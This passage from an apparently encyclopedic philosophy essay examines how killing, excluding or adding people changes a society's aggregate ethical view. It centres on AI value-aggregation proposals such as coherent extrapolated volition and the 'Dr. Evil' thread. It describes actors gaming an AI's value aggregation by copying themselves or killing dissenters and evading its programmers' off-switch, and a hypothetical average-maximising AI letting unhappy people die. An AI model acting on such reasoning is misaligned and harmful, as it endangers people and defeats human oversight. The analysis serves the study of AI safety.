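# Killing or excluding people with rival ethical views to change a society's aggregate view

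## What an aggregate of ethical views is, and how a change of population changes it

Societies settle many ethical questions by combining their members' views. For example, voters decide referendums on abortion or capital punishment, and hospital ethics committees take votes. Some philosophers also hold that what is right depends on what a population believes or wants. In all these cases, the result depends on whose views are counted. Someone who dislikes the result can try to change it by persuading people, but also by killing those who disagree or denying them a say.

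In a hypothetical village of 100 people that follows the majority on moral questions, 40 think eating animals is wrong and 60 think it is permissible. If one of the 40 kills 21 of the 60, the village has a majority, 40 to 39, for the view that eating animals is wrong, even though nobody has heard a new argument or changed their mind.

Seth Baum (2024) gives the general version of the case in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*. He imagines an artificial intelligence designed to act on the combined values of everyone currently alive. An actor who wants the system to follow one ethical framework kills everyone who supports any other. Only supporters of his framework remain, so the system identifies that framework as society's values and acts on it. Baum adds that such a system may give people an incentive to kill.

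### The terms

An aggregate view is the single ethical verdict or ranking that results from combining many individuals' views under a stated rule. The base population is the set of individuals whose views are combined. A person in that set has standing, a term that Baum (2020) borrows from law in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*. Baum uses "social choice ethics" for the position that the right ethical framework is the one that matches society's aggregate ethical views. He finds this position in several proposals for AI, including coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004. Under that proposal, a very powerful AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer, where those wishes agree. The rival approach is to choose an ethical view in advance, such as a utilitarianism that maximises the welfare of all sentient beings,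 and keep to it whatever society thinks.

Social choice ethics is a moral position, while social choice theory is the mathematical study of how groups can get from individual inputs to a collective output. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*, a vote for the first of two alternatives is written as 1 and a vote for the other as −1. The list of everyone's votes is a profile, and an aggregation rule is a function that assigns a collective decision to each profile. Majority rule selects the first alternative if the sum of the votes is positive and the second if it is negative. In the village, the sum was 40 − 60 = −20 before the poisoning and 40 − 39 = 1 after it.

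That definition ties the function to a fixed set of individuals, so majority rule among two people is a different function from majority rule among three. Strictly speaking, then, the poisoner has replaced a function of 100 votes with a function of 79. The best-known argument for majority rule does not cover this kind of act. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that accepts every combination of votes, treats all voters alike, treats both alternatives alike, and responds when voters switch sides. The last condition covers people who change their minds, but none of the four compares a group with the members who remain after some have died.

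Kenneth Arrow's framework, on which most later work builds, has the same limit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains that his problem arises only once the alternatives and the people are settled. Theorists in this tradition usually use "manipulation" to mean tactical voting, in which a voter misreports her preferences to get a better outcome. Baum uses the word for any action that changes the aggregate so that the resulting choice suits the actor better. His definition covers both murder and teaching an ethics class, so he needs a separate standard for telling good manipulations from bad ones.

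### Three decisions that come before the count

According to Baum's 2020 article, a society has many possible aggregate views, not the single one that the phrase "society's view" suggests. Which one results depends on three decisions.

Standing is the decision about who or what counts, such as whether to include children as well as adults. Measurement is the decision about how to find out what each of them thinks, and different methods can give different answers even for one person. Baum's example is an environmentalist who drives fast. A car that learned her values from her driving would speed, while one that learned them from her answers about how people ought to drive would save energy. He also cites a review of 41 studies of how people weigh the future against the present, in which the measured annual discount rates ranged from −6 per cent to infinity. Some of that spread reflects the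 goods in question, such as money or health, but much of it seems to come from the method of measurement. Aggregation is the decision about how to combine the individual views. One obvious method is to give each person one vote, though majority voting can produce a cycle with no winner when there are three or more options. Yudkowsky suggests instead that a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a minor, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

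A society can vote on any of these matters, but only through a process that already has voters, ballots and a way of counting. Women in the United States and elsewhere first gained the vote when men voted to give it to them. Somebody therefore has to make the initial decisions on other grounds, because there is no aggregate view to consult until they are made. Baum concludes that engineers cannot leave the problem to the machine, since the problem is how the machine should aggregate views. The village's custom of following the majority also depends on an unspoken decision to count only the villagers alive on the day, and without that decision the poisoning would have achieved nothing.

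### Four ways to change the result

A person who wants a different aggregate view, and who leaves the counting rule alone, has four routes open to him.

- Elimination changes the base population by killing holders of a rival view.
- Exclusion changes it by denying standing to people who remain alive.
- Addition changes it by creating or admitting holders of one's own view.
- Conversion leaves the population as it is and changes what its members think.

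Baum gives examples of each route. Members of the Ku Klux Klan used violence to keep Black Americans from voting. Israel has long pursued a fertility policy aimed partly at keeping a Jewish majority. If AI systems ever gained standing, someone could multiply votes by copying software. Conversion ranges from teaching ethics to forcibly assimilating a people. The routes also differ in who can use them. Whoever designs the process can write a rule that gives standing only to allies, while even an outsider with no authority over the design can kill rivals.

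How many people would each route have to involve? Let the base population have *n* members, of whom *a* hold view A and the rest hold view B, and suppose that an actor wants A's share to reach at least *t*. He is short of his target by

*D* = *tn* − *a*

supporters. If he converts *c* opponents, the supporters become *a* + *c* and the total stays at *n*, so he needs *c* ≥ *D*. If he eliminates *k* opponents, the supporters stay at *a* and the total falls to *n* − *k*. The condition *a* ≥ *t*(*n* − *k*) then gives *k* ≥ *D*/*t*. If he adds *m* supporters, both numbers grow, and *a* + *m* ≥ *t*(*n* + *m*) gives *m* ≥ *D*/(1 − *t*).

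In the village, *n* is 100 and *a* is 40. The formulas for a majority give 10 conversions, 20 killings or 20 additions, but each of these produces only a tie, so a strict majority requires one more person. The middle row of the table scores A as 1 and B as 0 and requires an average of at least 0.8, which means at least four fifths of the population must hold A.

| Target for view A | Opponents to eliminate | Supporters to add | Opponents to convert |
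|---|---|---|---|
| Strict majority | 21 | 21 | 11 |
| Average of at least 0.8 | 50 | 200 | 40 |
| Unanimity | 60 | impossible | 60 |

The actor never has to convert more people than he would have to eliminate. For a bare majority he has to convert only about half as many, because each conversion takes a vote from B and adds one to A, while each elimination only takes a vote from B. This advantage shrinks as the target rises and disappears at unanimity, where he must convert or eliminate all sixty supporters of B. A requirement of very wide agreement, which people often defend as a protection for minorities, therefore protects them less against killing than it seems to. Moving from a majority to unanimity multiplies the conversions needed by more than five but the killings by less than three.

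An actor who adds supporters instead must treble the village to reach an average of 0.8, giving 300 people of whom 240 hold A, and no number of newcomers will produce unanimity while a single opponent remains. For targets below one half, addition takes fewer people than elimination. With 10 supporters among 100 people and a target of one quarter, the actor would need to add 20 supporters or kill 60 opponents.

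Exclusion has no column of its own because its numbers are the same as those for elimination. Striking 21 opponents off the roll gives the same 40 to 39 result as poisoning them. Baum shows that a test internal to the process can rank exclusion as worse than killing, although one would expect a moral assessment to rank killing as worse. His test is whether a manipulation gives the process a better or a worse specification of standing, measurement or aggregation. Preventing an eligible person from voting fails the test, because her values should be counted and are not. Killing her is neutral if standing belongs to all living adults, because the dead have no standing and so nobody is missing from the count. The grounds for condemning the killing must then come from outside the test, either from a law against murder, if the society has made one through its own social choice process, or from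 an ethical theory that does not depend on the aggregate. A specification that makes killing neutral may well be a bad one, but that is a judgement about who should have standing, and so it is one of the decisions that come before the count.

The table also makes the killer's task look easier than it is, because it assumes that he can tell opponents from supporters. Suppose that a share *q* of his victims are opponents and the rest are his own side. He then needs more than 20/(2*q* − 1) deaths for a majority. If three victims in four are opponents, that means more than 40 deaths instead of 21, and if he strikes at random, so that *q* is about 0.6, he can't get a majority however many people he kills. He therefore needs a marker that correlates with the view, such as nationality. In an example of Baum's, one country builds an AI that gives standing to all living humans, and another country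 kills everyone in the first so that the AI follows the attackers' values. The killing may also change the survivors' views. A majority of 40 to 39 disappears if one of the forty is so appalled by the poisoning that he changes sides.

The number of people involved also does not measure how difficult a change is. Changing one person's mind may take years, and Baum expects the general prohibition on murder and the scale of killing needed in a large population to limit the use of elimination. He thinks states might still attempt it if the system acting on the aggregate view were powerful enough.

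### What an aggregate is for

Whether the poisoner has got what he wanted depends on why the village follows its majority. Baum lists three reasons people might have for basing an AI on society's aggregate view, and they apply to villages too. The procedural reason is that people should have a say in decisions that affect them. Yudkowsky appeals to it when he writes that an AI's programmers do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. The abstention reason is that the designers would rather leave ethical questions to everybody than answer them themselves. The wise crowd reason is that many people together give better answers than one person.

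Baum thinks the abstention reason fails because nobody can set up the process without making ethical decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation. The procedural reason is weaker but still holds, since designers who rely on an aggregate impose some of their own ethics, but less than they otherwise would. The wise crowd reason needs a standard by which the crowd's answers are better, and using the crowd's own views as that standard would be circular. Anyone who gives this reason already believes that some ethical answers are correct regardless of what the crowd thinks, which is in tension with the procedural aim of not imposing such answers on people.

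In *Epistemic Democracy*, List and Goodin (2001) describe an old debate among theorists of democracy over whether we want political outcomes to be right or to be fair, and note that one can justify democracy on either ground or both. Social choice ethics in its strict form adds the possibility that the aggregate determines what is right. An aggregate of ethical views can therefore make something right, be evidence of what is right, or serve as a fair procedure for people who disagree. Killing or excluding people with rival views threatens each of these three roles in a different way.

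Suppose the majority's view determines what is right. Then eating animals was permissible in the village on Monday and is wrong on Tuesday because of what the poisoner did. His manipulation has fully succeeded, which is a problem for the theory. Its defenders must either accept this result or explain why the new majority does not count.

If the majority view is only evidence of what is right, the poisoner has changed nothing about the ethics of eating animals. Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785 shows when a majority is good evidence. If voters judge independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right about a fact that does not depend on the vote, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. Three people who are each right 60 per cent of the time give a majority that is right 64.8 per cent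 of the time. Where individuals do worse than chance, larger groups do worse still, which gives some force to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's worry, quoted by Baum, that large parts of humanity may have "base or evil preferences". The poisoner chose his victims by their opinions, so he would have got his 40 to 39 majority whichever opinion was true. That majority is therefore no evidence for either opinion, and people who do not know how it came about may be badly misled.

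If the vote is seen as a fair procedure, there may be no correct answer for the village to miss. The complaint is then that twenty-one people had a claim to take part and the poisoner prevented them, and the thirty-nine surviving opponents can fairly ask why the result should bind them. The poisoner can at least reply that every villager alive on the day had one vote and that the tellers counted honestly. To reject this reply, a defender of the procedure has to say that its fairness also depends on how the voters came to be the only voters, which she can't establish from the count alone.

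## Dr. Evil kills everyone who disagrees with him

Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a machine far more powerful than any government would act on humanity's aggregate view, so anyone able to change that view would have a great deal to gain. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) explains volition with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond hidden in one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A because he guesses that it holds the diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His volition is what he would choose if he knew the facts, so it is for box B even though his decision is for box A.

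The AI would work out volitions of this kind for everybody. Besides supplying missing facts, it would ask what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were. For example, Yudkowsky imagines that Fred has decided to kill Steve, supposedly because Steve hurts others. In fact Fred hates Steve, though he believes that hatred never justifies killing. If Fred would be horrified at his plan once the hatred had faded, killing Steve is not part of his volition.

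### Whose wishes the AI would follow

Yudkowsky calls wishes coherent when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, are clear and predictable, and meet no strong opposition. Coherence rises as more people agree or care more, and falls as more people disagree. The AI would need wider agreement to bring about one particular future than to prevent one, and it would leave alone matters where people's wishes conflict. A later account of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, gives the example of an AI that saves people from a murderous machine but does not interfere with their pizza toppings. While writing the paper, Yudkowsky came to worry that requiring wide agreement would make a bad starting design too hard to replace, so he demoted some of these rules to features that humanity might choose later.

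The AI would start by extrapolating the wishes of the people alive when it runs. Those wishes could lead it to include others, such as chimpanzees or the dead, but those others would have no say in whether they are included. Arbital defends leaving out the dead partly on practical grounds. It argues that the living are a simple group that includes everyone in the current political process, and that the physicist Leo Szilard "won't rise from the grave and rebuke us". A murderer can exploit this reasoning, because the people he kills can't object either.

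Yudkowsky would give every living person equal weight, including the programmers. He wants to be fair and to avoid giving people a motive to fight over the AI's starting design. He asks what advice he would give to al-Qaeda terrorists who were building such a machine and sincerely feared getting it wrong. He would want them to extrapolate from everyone in the world, not only Muslims. They would want the same of him, so he follows the advice himself.

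Arbital describes equal weight as a Schelling point, an option that people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. A reader disputes this in a comment under the page, listing several rival schemes, such as weighting people by their present influence or counting everyone who has ever lived. The reader argues that equal weight is an odd way to prevent conflict, because it would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator. Equal weight also gives people a motive to kill opponents and gain allies, because if everybody alive counts equally, each opponent's death or extra ally shifts the aggregate view in their favour.

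### A trillion copies, or no opponents

Wei Dai's LessWrong post *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010) tells a story about extra allies. It is set in 2045, a week before the Singularity Institute, which published Yudkowsky's paper, is due to run CEV. Its rival, Dr. Evil, has lost the race to build an AI. He can scan a brain and run it as software, but too slowly to compete. However, CEV is supposed to weight all humans equally, and he reckons that a scanned human is still a human.

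Dr. Evil can store only a few hundred scans, but identical files compress extremely well, so he makes a trillion copies of himself. In case the AI treats identical copies as one person, he gives each a slightly different experience before adding it to the archive. If the world has nine billion other people, they have about 0.9 per cent of the weight.

A commenter in the same thread then suggested an easier method, saying that Dr. Evil "just needs to kill everyone else, or everyone who disagrees with him". This method needs no brain scanning. It also avoids the question that takes up much of the thread, whether a trillion nearly identical files are a trillion people, because nobody doubts that Dr. Evil's victims would be separate people. In discussing that question, one participant concluded that any ethical theory that depends on counting people "appears doomed".

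But killing is much harder to hide than an archive, which might escape notice for a week. The Institute's staff would notice billions of deaths if they survived, and Yudkowsky allows the programmers to switch the AI off at any time before the final launch. Dr. Evil would therefore have to kill or deceive them without preventing the launch.

### The verdict before the killings and the verdict after them

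The killing variant gives an argument against a strict form of social choice ethics, according to which an act is wrong if and only if the present aggregate view is that it is wrong.

1. Before the killings, the population includes the victims, and its aggregate view is that killing them would be wrong.
2. The killer removes people who hold that view.
3. The aggregate view of the survivors may then be that the killings were permissible.
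4. After the killings, the survivors' view is the only standard she accepts.
5. So after the killings she may have to say that nobody did anything wrong.

Step 3 includes the word "may" because people who share a killer's goal can still object to his methods. In the village of 100, suppose that 30 of the 40 people who oppose eating animals would approve of killing for the animals' sake, and the other 70 villagers would condemn it. After 21 meat eaters have died, the survivors oppose eating animals by 40 to 39, but they condemn the poisoning by 49 to 30. The poisoner would have to kill 41 meat eaters before a majority of the survivors approved, by 30 to 29.

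The theorist can still report that the old majority condemned the poisoning. But on her theory this is now only a fact about what some dead people thought, and it no longer determines whether the poisoning was wrong.

In the thread, the blogger Scott Alexander accepted a similar conclusion about copies of Dr. Evil. He wrote that the bug is in the universe, not in CEV, because once most conscious beings are Dr. Evil, it really is important to give him what he wants. Someone could argue much the same after a massacre, since the AI's actions can now benefit or harm only the survivors. That may be a reasonable view of what to do next, but it leaves open whether the massacre was wrong.

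The theorist might instead judge each act by the aggregate view just before it. The victims' views then count, and the poisoner loses by 70 to 30. But he can get round this by killing his opponents one at a time. A majority condemns each of the first 40 killings. Before the 41st the vote is tied at 30 each, and after it a majority approves of each of the remaining 29. To block this, the theorist has to judge the whole campaign by the aggregate view before it began, which means deciding how far back to look.

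Looking further back gives more authority to old prejudices. Yudkowsky asks whether the past should have a veto over the future, and imagines Americans of 1800 inspecting the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage. Judging by the earlier view also lets the killer keep what he gained. The theorist can call the murders wrong, but unless she also changes whose views count today, the survivors still decide whether anyone may eat animals. Nor does the earlier view protect a minority that the majority already wants dead.

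A right to life that holds whatever the majority thinks would protect that minority too. An aggregate view would then count only if nobody had killed people to produce it. Christian Rovner, who corresponded with Yudkowsky, worried that CEV rules out so little. Yudkowsky replied that he would not write a Bill of Rights into the starting design. He argues that an AI can learn about an inalienable right only from people who believe in it, and that programmers who impose their own list are taking over the world. If he wrote down ten rights, he would expect to get at least three wrong. He guesses that humanity's extrapolated wishes would add a Bill of Rights at the next stage. That may be too late, because the people who would have supported a right to life may already be dead.

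Yudkowsky allows at most a Last Judge, a tolerant and broad-minded person who looks at what the AI is going to do and can only approve or stop it. She could stop a result that rests on murder, but the murderer might kill her first. Yudkowsky's fear of getting three out of ten rights wrong is a weak reason to include none, because it supports a short list just as well. A right not to be killed for one's opinions would be a strong candidate for that list.

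It is harder to say what should happen once somebody has violated the right. In the thread, Jiro pointed out that Rome wiped out the Carthaginians and that nobody proposes adding a couple of million Carthaginians to the count to make up for it. If any past massacre invalidates an aggregate view, probably no living population has a valid one. Gunnar_Zarncke replied that the AI should disregard only changes people make to influence the count, and that societies forgive old crimes anyway.

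Gunnar_Zarncke compares CEV to a rich ancestor's legacy. Zarncke says that an heir who kills another heir after the ancestor's death usually loses his share, but one who kills beforehand keeps it unless the will makes an exception. The comparison suggests that the AI's designers must write in an exception themselves, such as a right to life. A test based on the killer's intention would also let off someone who killed people for their land and gained influence over the AI as a by-product.

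The theorist's remaining option is to give up the claim that the aggregate view settles what is wrong. The killings are then wrong because of what they did to the victims, whatever the survivors think. This is the most secure reply, since a killer can't change the verdict by changing the population. Yudkowsky himself writes that "A CEV has no moral authority", and that he would decline to help people get certain things even if they coherently wanted them. Arbital ties the word "right" to the extrapolated volition of the person who uses it, not to humanity's, so a horrified onlooker can call the killings wrong no matter who survives.

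AlexMennen suggested that designers should have the AI follow their own values instead of the aggregate. Anyone tempted to use the average of all human values must care a good deal about other people's wishes, so the two would usually give nearly the same result. In strange cases like Dr. Evil's, the designer's own values would stay closer to the original aim. Roko agreed about one such case, in which the vast majority want to torture a minority forever, but denied that anyone knows how far people's extrapolated wishes would normally differ. AlexMennen's suggestion also gives one person the power that equal weighting denies to everyone. A designer who keeps the aggregate for the sake of fairness can easily condemn Dr. Evil, but her machine will still reward him.

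### Repairs for copying

Most of the repairs in the thread aim to stop a trillion copies from counting as a trillion people. One is to give a mind less weight the more it resembles minds that the AI has already scanned, so that all the Dr. Evils together count for slightly more than one person. Tiiba compared this to an election with one vote per party, in which a handful of cranks would have almost as much influence as the Democrats. Blueberry offered a formula to similar effect. If Dr. Evil's wish to destroy the world counts for 1, his first copy's wish counts for 1/10, the next copy's for 1/100, and so on. The total can never exceed

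1 + 1/10 + 1/100 + … = 10/9.

Clustering of this kind makes large groups safer and small groups much more tempting targets. In a world with three views, two with billions of supporters and one with a thousand, killing the thousand makes almost no difference if each person gets one vote. If each cluster gets one vote, killing them removes a third of the total weight, whereas killing half the supporters of a large view achieves nothing. If Dr. Evil kills everyone who disagrees with him, only his own cluster remains and he gets everything.

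Blueberry also considered weighting people by their hours of distinct experience. Someone with 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, would count as one person, and a copy with one hour of its own would count as 1/300,000 of a person. Blueberry underestimated how many copies Dr. Evil would then need, thinking that ten trillion would overwhelm humanity. Seven billion people with 300,000 hours each have 2.1 quadrillion hours between them, so ten trillion copies would have less than half of one per cent of the total, and a majority would take more than two quadrillion. Weighting by computing time would also reduce his influence, since archived copies use hardly any. Neither measure protects anyone from murder, and if victims' hours leave the count when they die, Dr. Evil would have a reason to kill older opponents first because they carry more weight.

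Another commenter suggests using living people only to define the range of human minds, then extrapolating every possible mind within it. Adding a trillion near-copies of Dr. Evil would hardly widen that range. The same commenter concedes that killing everyone else would still work, and Alexandros found the same weakness, "gaming by genocide", in a similar scheme. To change the range, a killer would have to target people with unusual minds, because killing people in the middle would not move its edges.

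If the Institute ran CEV without warning and announced it afterwards, people who didn't know the count was coming couldn't kill to influence it. The commenter who suggested this admitted that the public would be suspicious of any organisation that did it. Secrecy also wouldn't stop insiders who knew the date, and it conflicts with one purpose Arbital gives for CEV, which is to let people agree in advance on what a future AI should do.

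Scott Alexander proposed that the AI commit to killing all the copies of anyone who had copied himself a trillion times, so that nobody who understood its code would try. Wei Dai asked whose wishes would lead the AI to make this commitment. If Dr. Evil already has 99 per cent of the weight, an AI that serves the aggregate has no reason to punish him. Alexander conceded that the threat could deter only later imitators.

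A threat to ignore murderers' wishes fails in the same way, because the AI would be consulting only the murderer and his friends. The programmers could build the threat in from the beginning, but then it would rest on their own moral judgement. It would also have to cover the murderer's supporters. Otherwise the AI would ignore Dr. Evil but still obey the people he spared for agreeing with him.

JGWeissman suggested extrapolating a few hand-picked moral philosophers first and letting their conclusions set the weights and exceptions for everyone else. The philosophers would probably treat a trillion Dr. Evils as one person. Unlike a weighting formula, they could also decide that murder victims keep their votes. JGWeissman would let the Singularity Institute choose the philosophers, arguing that people have to trust someone in the end. kodos96 objected that philosophers with so much power might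 as well write the moral code themselves. A killer would also need far fewer victims, since murdering a dozen well-chosen philosophers before the AI scans the panel might change the result as much as billions of murders would without a panel.

### Whether an extrapolated killer would repent

Defenders of CEV can reply that the AI would follow Dr. Evil's extrapolated wishes, not his present ones. Like Fred, the extrapolated Dr. Evil might be horrified by what he had done. Vladimir_Nesov argued that even the most twisted human probably keeps some sympathy for others, so other people's wishes would shape at least part of the result. Repentant survivors might ask the AI to work out what the dead had wanted and act on it.

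Other commenters thought this too hopeful. Baughn said it is more cautious to assume that Dr. Evil remains evil after reflection, perhaps because of brain damage. CarlShulman saw little evidence that thinking faster and knowing more would radically change something like a desire for status. Wei Dai noted that people also want to see their enemies suffer, and that this desire may outweigh a weak sympathy. dclayh pointed out that if a trillion copies of Dr. Evil each want to rule everyone, each also wants not to be ruled by the others, so their ambitions cancel out. This reply works only for copies, because a Dr. Evil who has killed everyone else has no rivals whose ambitions could cancel his.

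Extrapolation narrows the set of people with a reason to kill, because a killer gains only if his extrapolated wishes differ from those of his victims. Yudkowsky's terrorists expect that everyone who knew enough would accept Islam, so by their own reasoning they need not kill unbelievers before the AI runs. The danger comes from people who expect disagreement to persist under full information, or who don't trust the extrapolation. Mitchell_Porter went further and said that the AI would study how human minds make decisions in general, which would not require examining very many of them. If so, even a large massacre would hardly change the result. But giving everyone equal weight would then hardly matter either, and Yudkowsky does not assume so much agreement. He calls it a real possibility that 80 per cent of humanity would turn out selfish and vote to disenfranchise the other 20 per cent.

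Requiring coherence protects better against copying than against killing. Yudkowsky wants strength of feeling to count as well as numbers, so the remaining 0.9 per cent of humanity might block a trillion Dr. Evils by objecting strongly enough. blogospheroid hoped that the AI would notice something strange and ask its programmers to explain. Killing, however, removes the people who would object. Each dissenter's death makes the remaining wishes more coherent, and an AI that suspends itself when human wishes look too chaotic would have no reason to do so when everyone alive agrees. A killer also has more reason to kill the members of a determined minority if they can block what he wants.

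Protecting minorities in this way can also give them too much power. In a note added to the Arbital page in 2023, Yudkowsky accepts an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one version of Nick Bostrom's "parliamentary model". In that version, representatives of different views bargain, and if they fail to agree, one of them, drawn at random, becomes dictator. Suppose that 1 per cent really want to create a hell for everyone else, that the others would create a heaven, and that the hell is 100 times as bad as the heaven is good. For everyone else, failing to agree is then worth

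0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01,

which is worse than getting nothing. They would do better to give the 1 per cent the entire future in return for a promise not to create the hell. Under such a scheme Dr. Evil might need neither copies nor murders.

Wei Dai told the other commenters that he had begun to doubt preference utilitarianism, the view that we should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible and give everyone's equal weight. He meant the story as evidence against that view rather than to ask for a fix. He thought CEV shares two of the view's principles, which are to give people what they want rather than what you think is good for them, and to weight individuals equally when they want different things. A commenter objected that CEV is not itself an ethical theory of this kind, since preference utilitarianism is only something people might turn out to want after extrapolation.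 Even so, both principles are in CEV's starting design, and Dr. Evil exploits them before anyone's extrapolated wishes can replace them.

Wei Dai's diagnosis applies better to the copies than to the killings. If each copy is a person with preferences, a preference utilitarian can't easily dismiss a trillion of them. But she can condemn the killings, because they frustrate the victims' strong preference to go on living. This reply fails only if she ignores the preferences of people who no longer exist, as one commenter was willing to do, saying it was not his fault if somebody was dead. Giving people unequal weights would not help her, because Dr. Evil would still gain by killing his opponents as long as the dead had no weight.

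## Averages that rise when the dissatisfied die

Dr. Evil kills people to change what somebody else's machine will do. If the aggregate is an average of how happy or satisfied people are, whoever is trying to raise it may also have a reason to kill, because removing anyone who scores below the average raises it. A machine instructed to maximise the average might therefore kill unhappy people even if nobody had tampered with it.

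### Killing people below the average

Average utilitarians think we should maximise average happiness, while total utilitarians think we should maximise total happiness. Wolff notes that the two views generally lead to the same choices unless population size changes. He gives "executing the relatively miserable" as an example of a change that raises the average but lowers the total.

Suppose three people's lives will contain 90, 80 and 10 units of happiness, and the third person has 5 of his 10 units still to come. The average is 60. If someone kills him, the average among the two survivors is 85, although neither is happier and the victim has lost 5 units.

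Hurka (1982), in *Average Utilitarianisms*, names seven writers who had raised this objection, including Robert Nozick and Peter Singer. He replies that "average utilitarianism" covers several theories and that the objection doesn't apply to all of them. One theory adds up, over the whole of history, the average happiness of everyone alive at each moment. Hurka imagines a world in which almost everyone enjoys 1,000 units of happiness a year but one man enjoys only 900, on a scale where the best we manage today is 10. This theory requires us to kill him, because he lowers the average at every moment he is alive.

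Another theory adds up the happiness within each life and then averages these totals over all the lives that anyone ever lives. Killing the man lowers this average because his life still counts but contains less happiness. In the three-person example, his total falls from 10 units to 5, so the average falls to (90 + 80 + 5)/3 = 58.3.

An average utilitarian could instead keep the momentary average and add a rule against killing. Hurka took this approach in a 1983 paper, arguing that any principle about population needs extra constraints, especially against killing existing people. The blog post *Killing and Average Utility* (2010) objects that someone with this view would obey the rule but still hope for "some well-placed lightning strikes". The deaths would be bad even if nobody caused them, so the theory must be ranking outcomes wrongly. An AI that maximised a momentary average under a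 ban on killing would still have a reason to let an unhappy person drown.

In *The Sum of Averages*, Grill (2023) points out an exception to the whole-life reply. If the rest of someone's life would be so bad that every extra moment made her life worse overall, her early death would raise even the whole-life average. Grill finds this verdict intuitive but adds that it doesn't mean anyone should cause the death.

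### What the whole-life average leaves open

The whole-life average still gives people a reason to prevent births. Hurka supposes that lives so far have contained 100,000 units on average, but that future lives will contain only 90,000 because winter has disappeared. These lives would still be wonderful, since the best lives in the real world today contain 1,000 units on his scale. But each one would lower the average, so the theory implies that everyone should stop having children and let humanity die out.

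Preventing births can in turn be a reason to kill. Suppose the third person in the example will have a child if he lives, and the child's life will contain 20 units. The average over four lives is then (90 + 80 + 10 + 20)/4 = 50, whereas killing him before he has the child gives 58.3. Sterilising him would give 60, so someone maximising the average would kill him only if there were no other way to prevent the birth. Killing him would also raise the average over the three lives if the other two gained more than 5 units between them, for example by inheriting his house.

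The average also includes everyone who has already died. Derek Parfit objected that whether it is good to have a child would then depend partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. An average utilitarian could avoid this by counting only future happiness, but Hurka notes that some such theories again give a reason to kill. If our three people have 45, 40 and 5 units of happiness still to come, the average is 30, and it rises to 42.5 if the third person dies and is no longer counted.

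Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, show that people who count only the future can also end up manipulating each other. In their example, one person has to create either a short life with welfare 0 or a later life with welfare −1. A second person will then choose between creating three people with welfare 5 and one person with welfare 6. If he creates the short life, it will be over before she chooses, and she will create the one person with welfare 6 because she averages only over people who live from then on. He prefers the three, so he creates the worse life to steer her choice. With that life in her average, creating the three gives a better result than creating the one. He manipulates her in this way even though they share the same theory and information.

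Grill tries to solve the problem of the Egyptians by taking a separate average for each year and adding the averages. This requires deciding which years a life counts in. If it counts in every year it lasts, early deaths can again count as an improvement. Suppose one person lives to 80 with a lifetime well-being of 90, and another can either live to 80 with 50 or die at 70 with 48. If both live to 80, the average is 70 in each of 80 years, which adds up to 5,600. If the second person dies at 70, the average is 69 for 70 years and 90 for the last ten, which adds up to 5,730.

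Grill therefore counts each life only once, in the year it begins. Tarsney, Geruso and Spears object in *Egyptians, Aliens, and Okies* that his view can then rank an outcome higher even though the same people are all worse off in it. For example, if two people with welfare 10 are born in the same year, the sum of the yearly averages is 10. If they are born in different years and each has welfare 9, the sum is 18.

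Someone can also influence average utilitarians by adding lives. Tarsney and Thomas imagine that everyone in the Milky Way is an average utilitarian, everyone in the Andromeda galaxy is a total utilitarian, and the galaxies can exchange only messages. The Andromedans breed quintillions of small, short-lived animals with welfare close to zero and send proof. The average is now close to zero, so almost any life worth living raises it, and the inhabitants of the Milky Way start to behave like total utilitarians, as the Andromedans wanted, without changing their ethical views. In the three-person example, a fourth life of 20 units lowers the average from 60 to 50, but with a thousand extra lives at zero, it raises the average from about 0.18 to 0.20. Tarsney and Thomas think there may be few real opportunities to influence average utilitarians this way, because the universe may already contain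 so many lives that adding more would hardly change the average.

### Killing people and replacing them

The total view doesn't favour killing someone just because he is less happy than average, since his death removes the happiness he would have had from the total. But a killer can make up the loss by creating someone else. In the National Humanities Center's *Taking Life* (2011), Singer discusses this "replaceability argument" as it applies to animals. It assumes that we can replace a killed animal with another whose life will be as pleasant as the first animal's would have been.

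Singer says that whether a utilitarian accepts the argument depends on whose good counts. On the total view, creating a happy animal is a gain that can balance the loss of the one killed. On what he calls the prior existence view, we should consider only beings who will exist whatever we decide, so the replacement's happiness can't make up for the killing.

Singer thinks that persons, unlike animals that aren't self-conscious, are not replaceable. According to McMahan (2025), in *Are animals – and persons – morally "replaceable"?*, much of Singer's support for this comes from a "debit view" of preferences. On this view, killing someone thwarts her plans for the future, and creating another person doesn't cancel that debit. McMahan thinks the view is untenable. Even if it is right, it doesn't rule out all killing. A contributor to a National Humanities Center website discussion (2011) says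 the debit defeats the argument for replacement when the new person's life would be merely as good, but a large enough gain could still outweigh it.

*Killing and Average Utility* suggests another reply, that cutting a person's life short damages the life as a whole. This harm might easily exceed the gain from having someone slightly happier in her place. This reply, too, protects people from being killed only when the gain would be small.

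Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, considers cases in which everybody is killed and replaced. He is responding to a common argument against negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimise suffering. Critics say that a negative utilitarian who could painlessly kill everyone on Earth ought to do it. Knutsson replies that total utilitarians face equally strong objections. In a case he calls Suboptimal Earth, someone can kill every human or sentient being and replace them with new beings, such as sentient machines, who will have slightly more well-being in total. In Suboptimal Paradise, the people killed live in a world with no suffering at all. Total utilitarianism implies that the killings would be right in both cases.

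Knutsson doesn't claim that this refutes utilitarianism. He argues only that the threat of world destruction is no reason to prefer the total view to the negative one. He considers three replies that utilitarians make to smaller cases of killing, and finds that they help one view about as much as the other:

- They can say that the killing would be less objectionable than it sounds.
- They can say that it would almost never have the best results in real life.
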